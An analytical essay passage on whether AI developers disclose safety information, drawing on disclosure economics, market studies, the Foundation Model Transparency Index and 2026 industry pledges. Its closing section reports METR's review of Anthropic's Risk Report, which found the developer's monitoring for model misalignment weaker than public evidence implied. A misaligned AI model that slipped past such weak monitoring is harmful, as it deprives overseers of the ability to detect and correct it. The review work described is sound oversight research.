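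Polinsky and Shavell find this trade-off in their model of product risks. For any given stock of information, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms gather more information when they are allowed to withhold bad results, and this can outweigh the benefit of compulsory disclosure. In the working paper, they reach the same result when firms are liable only for harm they cause through negligence.

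The example assumes that customers don't penalise silence. Suppose instead that they are sceptical and treat a silent developer like one that published a bad result. A developer that skips the test then loses 4, while one that takes it loses only 1 on average. The developer therefore takes the test voluntarily, and customers can infer a bad result if it stays silent.

A duty to publish test results would change what customers infer from silence. If developers obey the law, a silent one can't be hiding a bad result, so customers conclude that it never tested and treat its product as average. A developer that doesn't test now loses nothing, while one that tests still loses 1 on average. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that testing depends on the disclosure rules in this way: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and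 disclose."

| Rule and audience | Payoff from testing | Payoff from not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, silence unpunished | +1 | 0 |
| Voluntary, sceptical customers | −1 | −4 |
| Must publish, customers treat untested products as average | −1 | 0 |

So the case for voluntary disclosure doesn't depend on customers being naive, though outsiders learn much more if customers are sceptical. In the first row, the developer tests more, but the public sees only the good half of the results.

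The outcome in the third row is less certain, because customers may treat a skipped test as a bad sign. If being untested lowers the developer's payoff by more than 1, the developer tests even though it must publish the results.

The example also leaves out repairs. Suppose the developer can fix a bad model for 5, including a second test, and customers then judge it by the repaired version. If the developer can stay silent without penalty, it hides the bad result and leaves the danger in place, because the repair would cost 5 and earn only 4. If it must publish, it repairs the model, because losing 1 is better than losing 4. Testing then has an expected gain of ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 − 1 = 0.5, so the developer still tests. A duty to publish discourages testing here only when a repair costs more than 6. The argument for voluntary disclosure is therefore strongest for dangers that developers can't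 fix cheaply, and those may be the ones the public most needs to hear about.

Officials could require the test as well as the disclosure. The developer in the example would then lose 1 on average, and the public would see every result. This should work for known dangers with established tests. It is harder for new ones, because requiring a named test doesn't make a developer look for dangers that the test doesn't cover.

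Someone also has to decide how demanding the tests should be. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model sellers who don't know the quality of their goods and can choose which test to take. In their model, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and a planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark. Developers who test voluntarily may therefore still choose tests that reveal too little.

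Heavier penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes buyers damages if it is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as it becomes more likely to be caught. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. That reasoning applies only when the damages go to the buyer, so a fine paid to the state might work better.

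One compromise is to report some information only to government, as Kolt and colleagues propose. A bad result should hurt a developer less if only officials see it than if customers do. In the example, testing is still worthwhile for the developer as long as its loss from confidentially reporting a bad result is less than 2. Officials would then learn about dangers that developers might not have looked for if they had to publish the results, but customers would have to trust officials to act.

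## Do people read missing information as bad news?

Unravelling depends on an audience that assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists have looked for this behaviour in laboratory games and in markets for food, films and health insurance. They have mostly found that people trust silence too much, so withholding information remains profitable. In some markets, though, many silent firms had nothing to hide, so assuming the worst would also have been a mistake.

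### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to reveal it. A receiver then has to act on what the sender reveals, or on the sender's silence. According to the theory, all but the worst senders should reveal what they know.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they expected of each other, senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information.

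A made-up example shows why the receivers are at fault. Suppose a sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender wants the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wants to guess correctly. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 do best to say nothing. The average hidden number is then 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average. A sender with a 2 who followed the theory and revealed it would get a guess of 2 instead of 2.5.

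Telling developers who understand their customers this well that silence looks bad won't make them disclose more, because they know that customers don't judge silence very harshly. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should instead help customers understand what silence means.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information when they did not get repeated feedback. This suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. But a company that buys an AI model without a safety report may never learn what the report would have contained, and rare catastrophes don't happen often enough for anyone to learn about them by repetition.

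It is also fairly easy to be sceptical in the laboratory. The receiver has one sender to think about and can see that it has revealed nothing, whereas shoppers are thinking about other things as well.

### Salad dressing

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most American foods, manufacturers could choose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. A missing label was therefore a good clue that a dressing was fatty, but shoppers could not tell exactly how fatty, because fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings. Once labels became compulsory, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

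If shoppers had assumed that every unlabelled dressing was as fatty as a dressing can be, none of the new labels could have been bad news. But the fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers were naive. Suppose three unlabelled dressings contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A shopper who knows this but can't tell the bottles apart expects 14 grams from each, so labels would make the fattest dressing look worse than expected and the leanest look better. A naive shopper who expected 8 grams from any unlabelled bottle would think worse of all three. The fattest dressing loses sales in both cases, so one would need to know how sales of the leaner unlabelled dressings changed to tell which kind of shopper was more common.

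The highest-fat dressings had been selling better than they would have with a label. Mathios regards unravelling as an important force in this market, and it did separate low-fat dressings from the rest, but it was much less useful for telling a fatty dressing from a very fatty one. A comparable AI scheme would identify the safest developers and leave everyone guessing about the others.

### Films that critics didn't see

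Hollywood studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they don't, and the first reviews come out after the opening weekend. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue in the United States.

The withheld films were generally poor. Critics later gave them an average score of 30 out of 100, and none scored above 67, according to the companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013). The extra revenue is relative to films of similar quality, budget and advertising. It rose to between 35% and 55% when Brown and colleagues compared withheld films only with those that a studio might plausibly have withheld.

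Audiences seem to have been disappointed by the withheld films, which fans rated about half a point lower, out of ten, than comparable films that critics had seen. The revenue gap was also smaller in Mexico, where films usually open later and people can read the American reviews first.

To explain this, Brown and colleagues use a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Suppose film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Someone who gives no thought to the studio's motives expects a withheld film to be average, at 50. Someone who assumes that everyone else thinks this way expects studios to withhold everything below 50, so they expect withheld films to average 25. A third person, who thinks the audience is an equal mix of the first two, expects studios to withhold everything below 37.5, so they expect withheld films to average 18.75. Few people reason far enough to expect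 zero. This model fitted the data better than one with fully rational audiences, and the number of steps it implied for filmgoers was close to the number found in laboratory experiments.

Brown and colleagues warn that withheld films may have earned more for some other reason. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they might pick bad films with excellent trailers. If so, heavy marketing should help withheld films in particular, but it was associated with lower revenue. A more serious weakness is that the revenue gap was not statistically significant from 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld about 6% of films. It comes mainly from 2006 to 2009, when they withheld about 18%.

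Releasing films without reviews became three times as common, although under the unravelling argument it should have become rarer as studios and audiences worked out what the other was thinking. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios noticed bad films doing well without reviews and learned faster than their audiences did.

Many filmgoers probably didn't know that critics hadn't seen the film. Failing to notice silence has the same effect on revenue as noticing it and drawing no conclusion, but they are different problems, and a prominent notice would help with the first. When Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show restaurants' hygiene scores on the site, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others (*Digitizing Disclosure*, 2018). Jin and Leslie had also found, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, that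 demand responded to hygiene after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows.

The studios also needed to stay silent for only a few days. A developer that publishes its system card weeks after a launch could likewise win customers before they see the bad news, and still be listed as one that discloses.

### Good restaurants that kept quiet

In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began offering restaurants a hygiene grade from A to D. When an inspector arrives unannounced, the manager decides whether to take part. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade online. If not, it lists the restaurant as "not participating". Full details of the inspection appear online either way, so a determined diner can work out the missing grade.

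Conditions here are nearly ideal for unravelling, since the grade is free and the county vouches for it. Yet *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A, so a diner who assumed the worst about every restaurant without a posted grade would have been badly wrong about roughly half of them.

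Some of the pattern fits the theory. Restaurants with an A were more likely to take part than those with a B, and B restaurants were more likely to than those with a C or D. But among the A restaurants, which could have up to three minor violations, the cleanest were less likely to take part than those that barely qualified. Restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better past inspections were also less likely to take part, again only among the As.

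Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignalling, in which the best firms stay silent to set themselves apart from good firms eager to prove themselves. *False Modesty*, which discusses the same restaurants, asks what happens if people treat boasting about good news as bad news.

This can be rational. Suppose there are equal numbers of excellent, decent and dirty restaurants, worth 100, 60 and 0 to diners. Only excellent and decent restaurants can get an A. Diners also read reviews, which are good for 95% of excellent restaurants, half of decent ones and no dirty ones. If only decent restaurants post their grades, diners value a posted A at 60. They value a silent restaurant with good reviews at 100, because it must be excellent, and a silent one with bad reviews at about 5, because it is almost certainly dirty.

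An excellent restaurant can then expect about 95 if it stays silent and 60 if it posts its grade, so it stays silent. A decent restaurant's reviews may be bad, so it can expect only about 52 from silence, and it posts. Both choose correctly, and diners who combine the grades with the reviews are rarely wrong.

Restaurants may also stay out for more ordinary reasons. Managers have to opt in before the inspection, when they don't yet know the result, and a restaurant with mostly regular customers may see no reason to. Bederson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations, including uncertainty about the grade and diners' existing knowledge. They found that some mattered, but the pattern among A restaurants remained.

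Countersignalling works in the restaurant example because an A doesn't distinguish excellent restaurants from decent ones. A pledge also gives every signatory the same credit, so a developer with a very good reputation might not sign one that mediocre companies are eager to join. It has less reason to withhold a detailed system card, which could show how much better its results are. Countersignalling also requires customers to have another source of information, like the restaurant reviews, and for many AI risks they don't have one.

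### Health plans with other reasons for silence

American health plans didn't all disclose their quality either. By the end of 1998, fewer than half of health maintenance organisations, which limit patients' choice of doctors to control costs, had applied for accreditation from the independent body that assesses them. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, found that plans disclosed their quality to set themselves apart from competitors. After she allowed for differences in cost and demand, disclosure was less common in highly competitive markets.

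Plans with more competitors disclosed less, even though they had more need to prove that they were good. This is plausibly because plans with equally good published scores have little left to compete on except price. Whatever the reason, competition among AI developers may not be enough to make them disclose.

*Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* (Jung, 2010) argues that a high-quality health plan may stay silent if it expects disclosure to attract high-risk members, who cost more to insure. Jung found that unravelling was an important reason for disclosure but, as with salad dressing, did not fully explain it.

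A company also loses little by staying silent if few people use the information that others publish. Jin and Sorensen (2005), in *Information and Consumer Choice*, studied how retired US government employees chose health plans. People might pick a highly rated plan for other reasons, such as its reputation, so Jin and Sorensen also obtained unpublished ratings and measured how strongly people favoured good plans without seeing their ratings. Published ratings influenced choices, especially among people choosing a plan for the first time, but changed only a very small fraction of decisions.

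### A market with ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues' study of an artificial market is the closest of these studies to AI. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were poor.

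Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones. A low label therefore always meant a poor system, while a high label made a good system more likely but did not guarantee it. The table shows how often a delegated decision should have been right. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

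| Poor systems out of ten | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen by high label | Decisions that participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines the groups with and without labels, because labels made no significant difference to how much people delegated. Labels did change which systems people chose. They added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions in the market with three poor systems, and about 0.8 in the market with six. With nine poor systems, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. In that market, the average participant would have done better never to delegate, with or without labels, but people still delegated a third of their decisions.

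Participants found out after every decision whether it was right, but their estimates of how common poor systems were did not improve significantly over time. They overestimated when only three systems were poor and underestimated when six or nine were. So feedback doesn't always produce the right amount of suspicion, at least when it comes one noisy result at a time and the pool of systems changes after each decision.

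In another group of 30 people, nine systems were poor and one was good, but participants could see both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good one with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had delegated every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that possible reasons include overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI.

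Unravelling is supposed to start with the best developers disclosing. If customers respond only weakly to proof that a system is excellent, those developers have less reason to publish it, however customers interpret silence.

The experimenters, rather than the sellers, decided what to show for all ten systems at once, so a missing label gave no information about any particular system. The experiment therefore tests how well people use information, but not how they interpret a seller's silence or which sellers would be silent.

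If sellers in the market with six poor systems could have hidden their labels, the four with low labels would presumably have done so. Participants would have needed little scepticism to avoid them, because even someone who took an unlabelled system for an average one would have preferred a high label. But every system in the experiment cost the same. A silent developer's model may be cheaper or more convenient, and then scepticism matters a lot. Someone who thinks an unlabelled system is average expects it to be right 45% of the time, which is 20 percentage points below a system with a high label. Someone who realises that it must be poor knows the gap is 50 points, and would want a much bigger discount.

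### Insurers, regulators and other professionals

None of these studies tested professional readers, on whom the market-based case for AI disclosure relies. The closest evidence on expertise that Erlei and colleagues cite comes from medicine. In one study, radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its advice was certain, but failed to adjust properly when the advice was uncertain. In another, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement sensibly. Both studies concern how experts use information they have, and the findings may not apply to how experts interpret missing information.

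The other studies give some reason to expect professionals to be more sceptical. Receivers in the laboratory lacked repeated feedback, and film studios, which handle many releases and see the takings from each, seem to have learned faster than people who go to the cinema a few times a year. An insurer that covers thousands of companies against cyberattacks can check whether those that left questions blank claimed more, and it loses money if it is too trusting.

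A procurement officer who buys one AI system every few years has much less to learn from. A regulator may see many companies but very few serious accidents, and it doesn't lose money on its mistakes as an insurer does. So professionals are most likely to be sceptical of missing information about common, insurable harms. If a danger has never caused an accident, experts, like everyone else, have to work out from first principles what silence about it means.

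More developers disclose when sceptics make up a larger share of customers. In the earlier example with naive readers, the bottom third of developers stay silent if half of customers are sceptics, but only the bottom 9% do if 90% are. A company that sells mainly to banks and hospitals should therefore feel more pressure to disclose than one whose customers download an app.

The example of the Maricopa County restaurants suggests that professionals can be too sceptical. A buyer who rejected every supplier that hadn't published a safety report could lose some very good ones. Professionals can usually avoid this by asking for the missing result. A large customer learns much more from a supplier's refusal of a direct request than from its never having published anything.

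### When software does the reading

*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper on company forecasts that Bertomeu has presented, predicts that AI reading tools make silence less damaging to the company that stays silent. This may be surprising, because an AI tool can read a long system card in seconds, while few people will read one from beginning to end.

In the paper's model, human readers sometimes miss a disclosure. An AI tool never does, but it may mistake something unrelated for a disclosure when a company has withheld its information. These mistakes help silent companies in two ways. Some get credit for news they never published, and readers who know the tool makes mistakes give less credit to companies whose good news is real.

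The effect depends on how often each kind of reader makes mistakes. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and human readers miss a quarter of all disclosures. They can't tell a developer that hid its score from one whose disclosure they missed. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example where a quarter of developers had no evidence, so developers with scores below 1/3 stay silent.

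Now suppose a tool finds every disclosure but invents a score for a quarter of silent developers, and that its inventions look like real scores. If the developers below 0.25 are silent, customers value them at 0.125 when the tool reports nothing, and at 0.59 on average when it invents a score. A silent developer can therefore expect

¾ × 0.125 + ¼ × 0.59 ≈ 0.24

A developer with a true score of 0.25 gets about 0.24 whether or not it discloses, because customers mark down every disclosed score slightly in case the tool made it up. The disclosure threshold is therefore 0.25. In general, the threshold in this example equals the share of silent developers for which the tool invents a score. The tool would have to invent scores for more than a third of them to keep more developers silent than the forgetful humans did.

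The paper tests its prediction using the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares companies followed by financial analysts with technical training, who are presumably more likely to use AI, with companies that have no such analysts. After the launch, the first group reduced its voluntary forecasts relative to the second by 19.8% of the average rate. The drop was larger for companies with foreign operations, which are harder to understand. Investors absorbed information faster, but share prices did not contain significantly more of it overall. Analysts following the first group also reacted less to the forecasts it did publish, as one would expect if they were wary of invented ones.

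These results fit the model, but the evidence that AI caused them is indirect because nobody observed which analysts used ChatGPT. The paper assumes that analysts with technical degrees used it more, and supports this with a survey in which 46% of workers with such degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. That gap seems small for such a large fall in forecasts, unless the technically trained analysts also used the tools much more intensively. The version of ChatGPT in question is also four years old. When the researchers asked it about companies' forecasts 10,000 times, it often gave one that didn't exist, especially for companies that had withheld theirs. Newer models probably do this less.

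A tool could also check for omissions directly, by comparing a system card with a list of the tests that similar developers report and telling the customer which ones are missing. This would help customers who don't notice omissions, but they would still have to decide how to interpret them. If the tool only reports whether a model is safe, that interpretation is already built into its answer instead of being left to the customer.

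## Which AI developers disclose, and what they leave out

Outsiders can't directly measure what AI developers withhold, because they don't know what the developers know. Researchers have instead drawn up lists of things a developer could disclose and checked which of them are public. The best-known list belongs to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.)

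### The 2025 Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, uses 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

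Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies each for a report on its flagship model, and seven sent one. The researchers then used public documents to write reports for six other companies that they considered too important to leave out, and scored all thirteen.

A year earlier, 14 of 19 companies had submitted reports. Seven of them did so again, and no new companies joined. The share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The average score fell from 58 to about 41. There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition, and the scores are for models that are now several generations old, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

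| Company | Score out of 100 | Submitted a report | Computing indicators met | Risk indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 41 | Yes | 11% | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | 22% | 20% |
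| Alibaba | 26 | No | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | No | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | No | 11% | 0% |

Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined to take part, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses.

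That last reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risk, so it wants assurances that an ordinary user wouldn't ask for. This fits the idea that professional buyers can push developers to disclose. But Amazon's AI business also serves mainly companies, and it scored only 39. IBM and Writer also don't have the most capable models, so they may disclose more in order to compete on trust instead.

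### How much of the fall is real

For 2025, the researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. Many are now stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a reproducible test, it must publish the code and prompts.

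Some changes to the Index made points easier to get. Developers now need to report on only their five largest sources of data, rather than all of them. A company that lacks some information, such as the energy use of rented computers, can generally earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that has it. This partly addresses the problem that a developer can't prove it has nothing to disclose. The company's statement may still be false, but outsiders can ask the firm it named.

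The set of companies changed too. Nine appear in both editions, and their average score fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of about six points instead of 17. The four companies scored for the first time (xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek) averaged only 21.5, which accounts for much of the remaining difference. By subtraction, the five developers that appeared in 2024 but not in 2025 must have averaged a little over 60, more than the nine that stayed, so the departures weren't concentrated among the most secretive developers. Some of the five may not have chosen to leave, because the Index excludes non-profit developers and companies that hadn't released a model that year.

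Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its transparency score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, partly because the public could not download its new flagship model. IBM's score, however, rose from 64 to 95.

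### The company that sent no report

Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025, yet it scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, four of the seven companies that did. DeepSeek also didn't submit one, and it scored one point higher than Meta.

Anthropic had already published a lot elsewhere, and it discussed its draft score with the researchers at length. Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before. Anyone who classified companies as open or secretive by whether they submitted reports would have misclassified Anthropic.

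On average, though, the companies that submitted reports scored 54 and the others scored 25. This could be because secretive companies don't submit reports, or because reports contain information outsiders would never find, such as an organisation chart. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as whether anyone can download the model. Companies with their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these, and the others met 3.5.

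The remaining gap is probably a little larger than it looks, because every company meets two of the six indicators (terms of use and a log of changes). On the other four, companies that submit reports average 2.6 and those that don't average 1.5. So companies that don't submit reports seem more secretive, but four indicators and thirteen companies are too few to establish how much of the 29-point gap this explains.

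Information often seems to be missing because nobody has asked for it. All thirteen companies could respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average by almost ten points. In 2024, when the researchers asked for reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A developer hiding something dangerous would be unlikely to reveal it just because researchers asked, so many of these gaps were presumably about things the companies didn't much mind disclosing.

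### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues instead examined whether companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%.

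Earlier signatories tended to score higher. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Early joiners among American utilities had also done more than late ones, but among the AI companies it is hard to separate being early from being large. The first seven were Inflection and the six companies that now belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six have the highest scores. Apple also signed only five months before the cut-off date.

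Low scores may partly reflect how poorly the commitments fit some companies. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights has little relevance to them. Also, only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, so a company could fulfill the other seven without disclosing it and still score badly.

The Transparency Index provides some evidence that this happened. By 2025, eight of its thirteen companies had disclosed how they protect their model weights, and some did so because they were asked to for the Index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

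Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their study doesn't show which companies sign such commitments. The Index allows a rough comparison between signatories and other companies. Its six White House signatories averaged 48 and the other seven companies averaged 35, but without IBM the signatories' average drops to 38. Four of the other seven are foreign and had less reason to make promises to the White House. This is very weak evidence that signatories are more open than non-signatories, and no evidence on whether they are safer.

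The two studies also rank companies differently. OpenAI has the highest score on the White House commitments but is below average on the Index. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Index but isn't among the top six for the commitments. The commitments deal largely with safety testing, security and research, while a third of the Index is about the resources used to build a model, so a company can be open about one and secretive about the other.

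### Signing one pledge and refusing the next

If some companies are persistently unwilling to take part, the same companies should be missing from every list of signatories. Three pledges from the autumn of 2026 can be used to test this.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but their companies didn't sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not.

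The Dumfries House Principles came out in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles include making models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. This list is partial, so Meta and Amazon may have signed too.

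| Developer | White House, 2023–24 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 | Report for the 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Not named | Yes |
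| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Not named | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | Not named | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Not named | No |
| xAI or SpaceX | No | Yes | No | Not named | No |

Of these ten developers, only OpenAI took part in everything. Microsoft refused the American pledge but signed the French one, and Meta did the reverse. So large Western developers don't seem to refuse consistently. An official who treated absence from the September list as a warning sign would have worried about Microsoft and Amazon but not about xAI, which had tied for the lowest score on the Index.

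Disclosure also changes over time within a single scheme. Of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions of the Index, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

The table is biased because it includes only companies that signed something. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney, which the Index scored, are on none of the published lists of signatories. They may consistently stay out of such pledges, or the Chinese companies may never have been invited, since the sponsors were Western governments and a British charity. DeepSeek responded to the Index researchers about its draft score, which a company determined to avoid all scrutiny presumably wouldn't have done.

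A pledge's sponsor and wording seem to matter a lot. Stan reports, citing Semafor and Politico, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the Joint Commitment and circulated the draft. The resulting pledge was a single page with no penalties and no timetable. A company that helps write a pledge can make sure it contains nothing awkward, so even a risky company has no need to stay out, and the list of signatories will look complete.

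The signatories have since accepted deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors. By 31 January 2027, each also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan describes these promises as voluntary. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The signatories have not promised to publish what the auditors find, and if the findings stay private, outsiders will be able to check only that each company has an auditor.

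### What participants leave out

Nearly all the companies in the Index publish something about their models, but the gaps in their disclosures become clearer when one considers how much a reader could check.

| Companies out of 13 that | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what they considered or worked on | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Publish test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Let outsiders reproduce the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

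Nine companies say which risks they considered, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, compared with twelve for capabilities. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that capability results help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue. The comparison also suggests that lack of time or staff isn't the main problem, because companies that could run and publish one kind of test could presumably have done some of the other.

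Even the capability results are less informative than they look, because no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions will score too high, and readers can't tell which scores to discount.

Model cards also lack more basic facts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI met none of the indicators on the model itself, which cover facts such as its size, architecture and the other models it derives from. Similarly, Chae and colleagues found vague safety fields in the cards of popular downloadable models.

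The largest developers disclose less than the rest about computing power, but more about risks and safeguards. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) met on average 9% of the indicators on computing power, compared with 36% for the other eight companies. The five averaged 40% on risks and 52% on safeguards, while the others averaged 28% on both.

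Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about computing power for the models that probably took the most to train. This looks like adverse selection, since computing power is a rough guide to how capable a model is. Yet the same developers disclose more than average about dangers. They seem to be protecting their methods from competitors, as the economic models with a disclosure cost predict. Google told the researchers that the amount of computing power it used, combined with other details, could reveal its approach. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary.

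Companies also disclose more about some of their models than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about documentation, based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. Eight models tied for third place with 31, including downloadable models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

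Microsoft had declined to take part in the Index, and Meta had ranked near the bottom. The two studies measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but these companies evidently can document a model well. Most of the eight are small models that are cheap to train, and their cards reveal little about how the companies build their best ones. A company could cite such cards as proof of its openness while publishing much less about the models that matter most for risk.

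Developers can also rewrite their safety frameworks without announcing it, so a reader who checks a document once may miss later changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure how much developers do this.

### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

To find out whether an omission matters, someone has to see both the public version of a document and what the company left out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw both in 2026, when Anthropic gave it unpublished material.

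Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. The public version is redacted and includes a section explaining the scope of the redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

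Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest known case of an omission that made a frontier developer look safer. It doesn't show that Anthropic left the examples out for that reason, since they may have contained details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

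Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But if companies with a veto used it on the harshest reviews, the published ones would be a favourable selection, even if everything in them were true.

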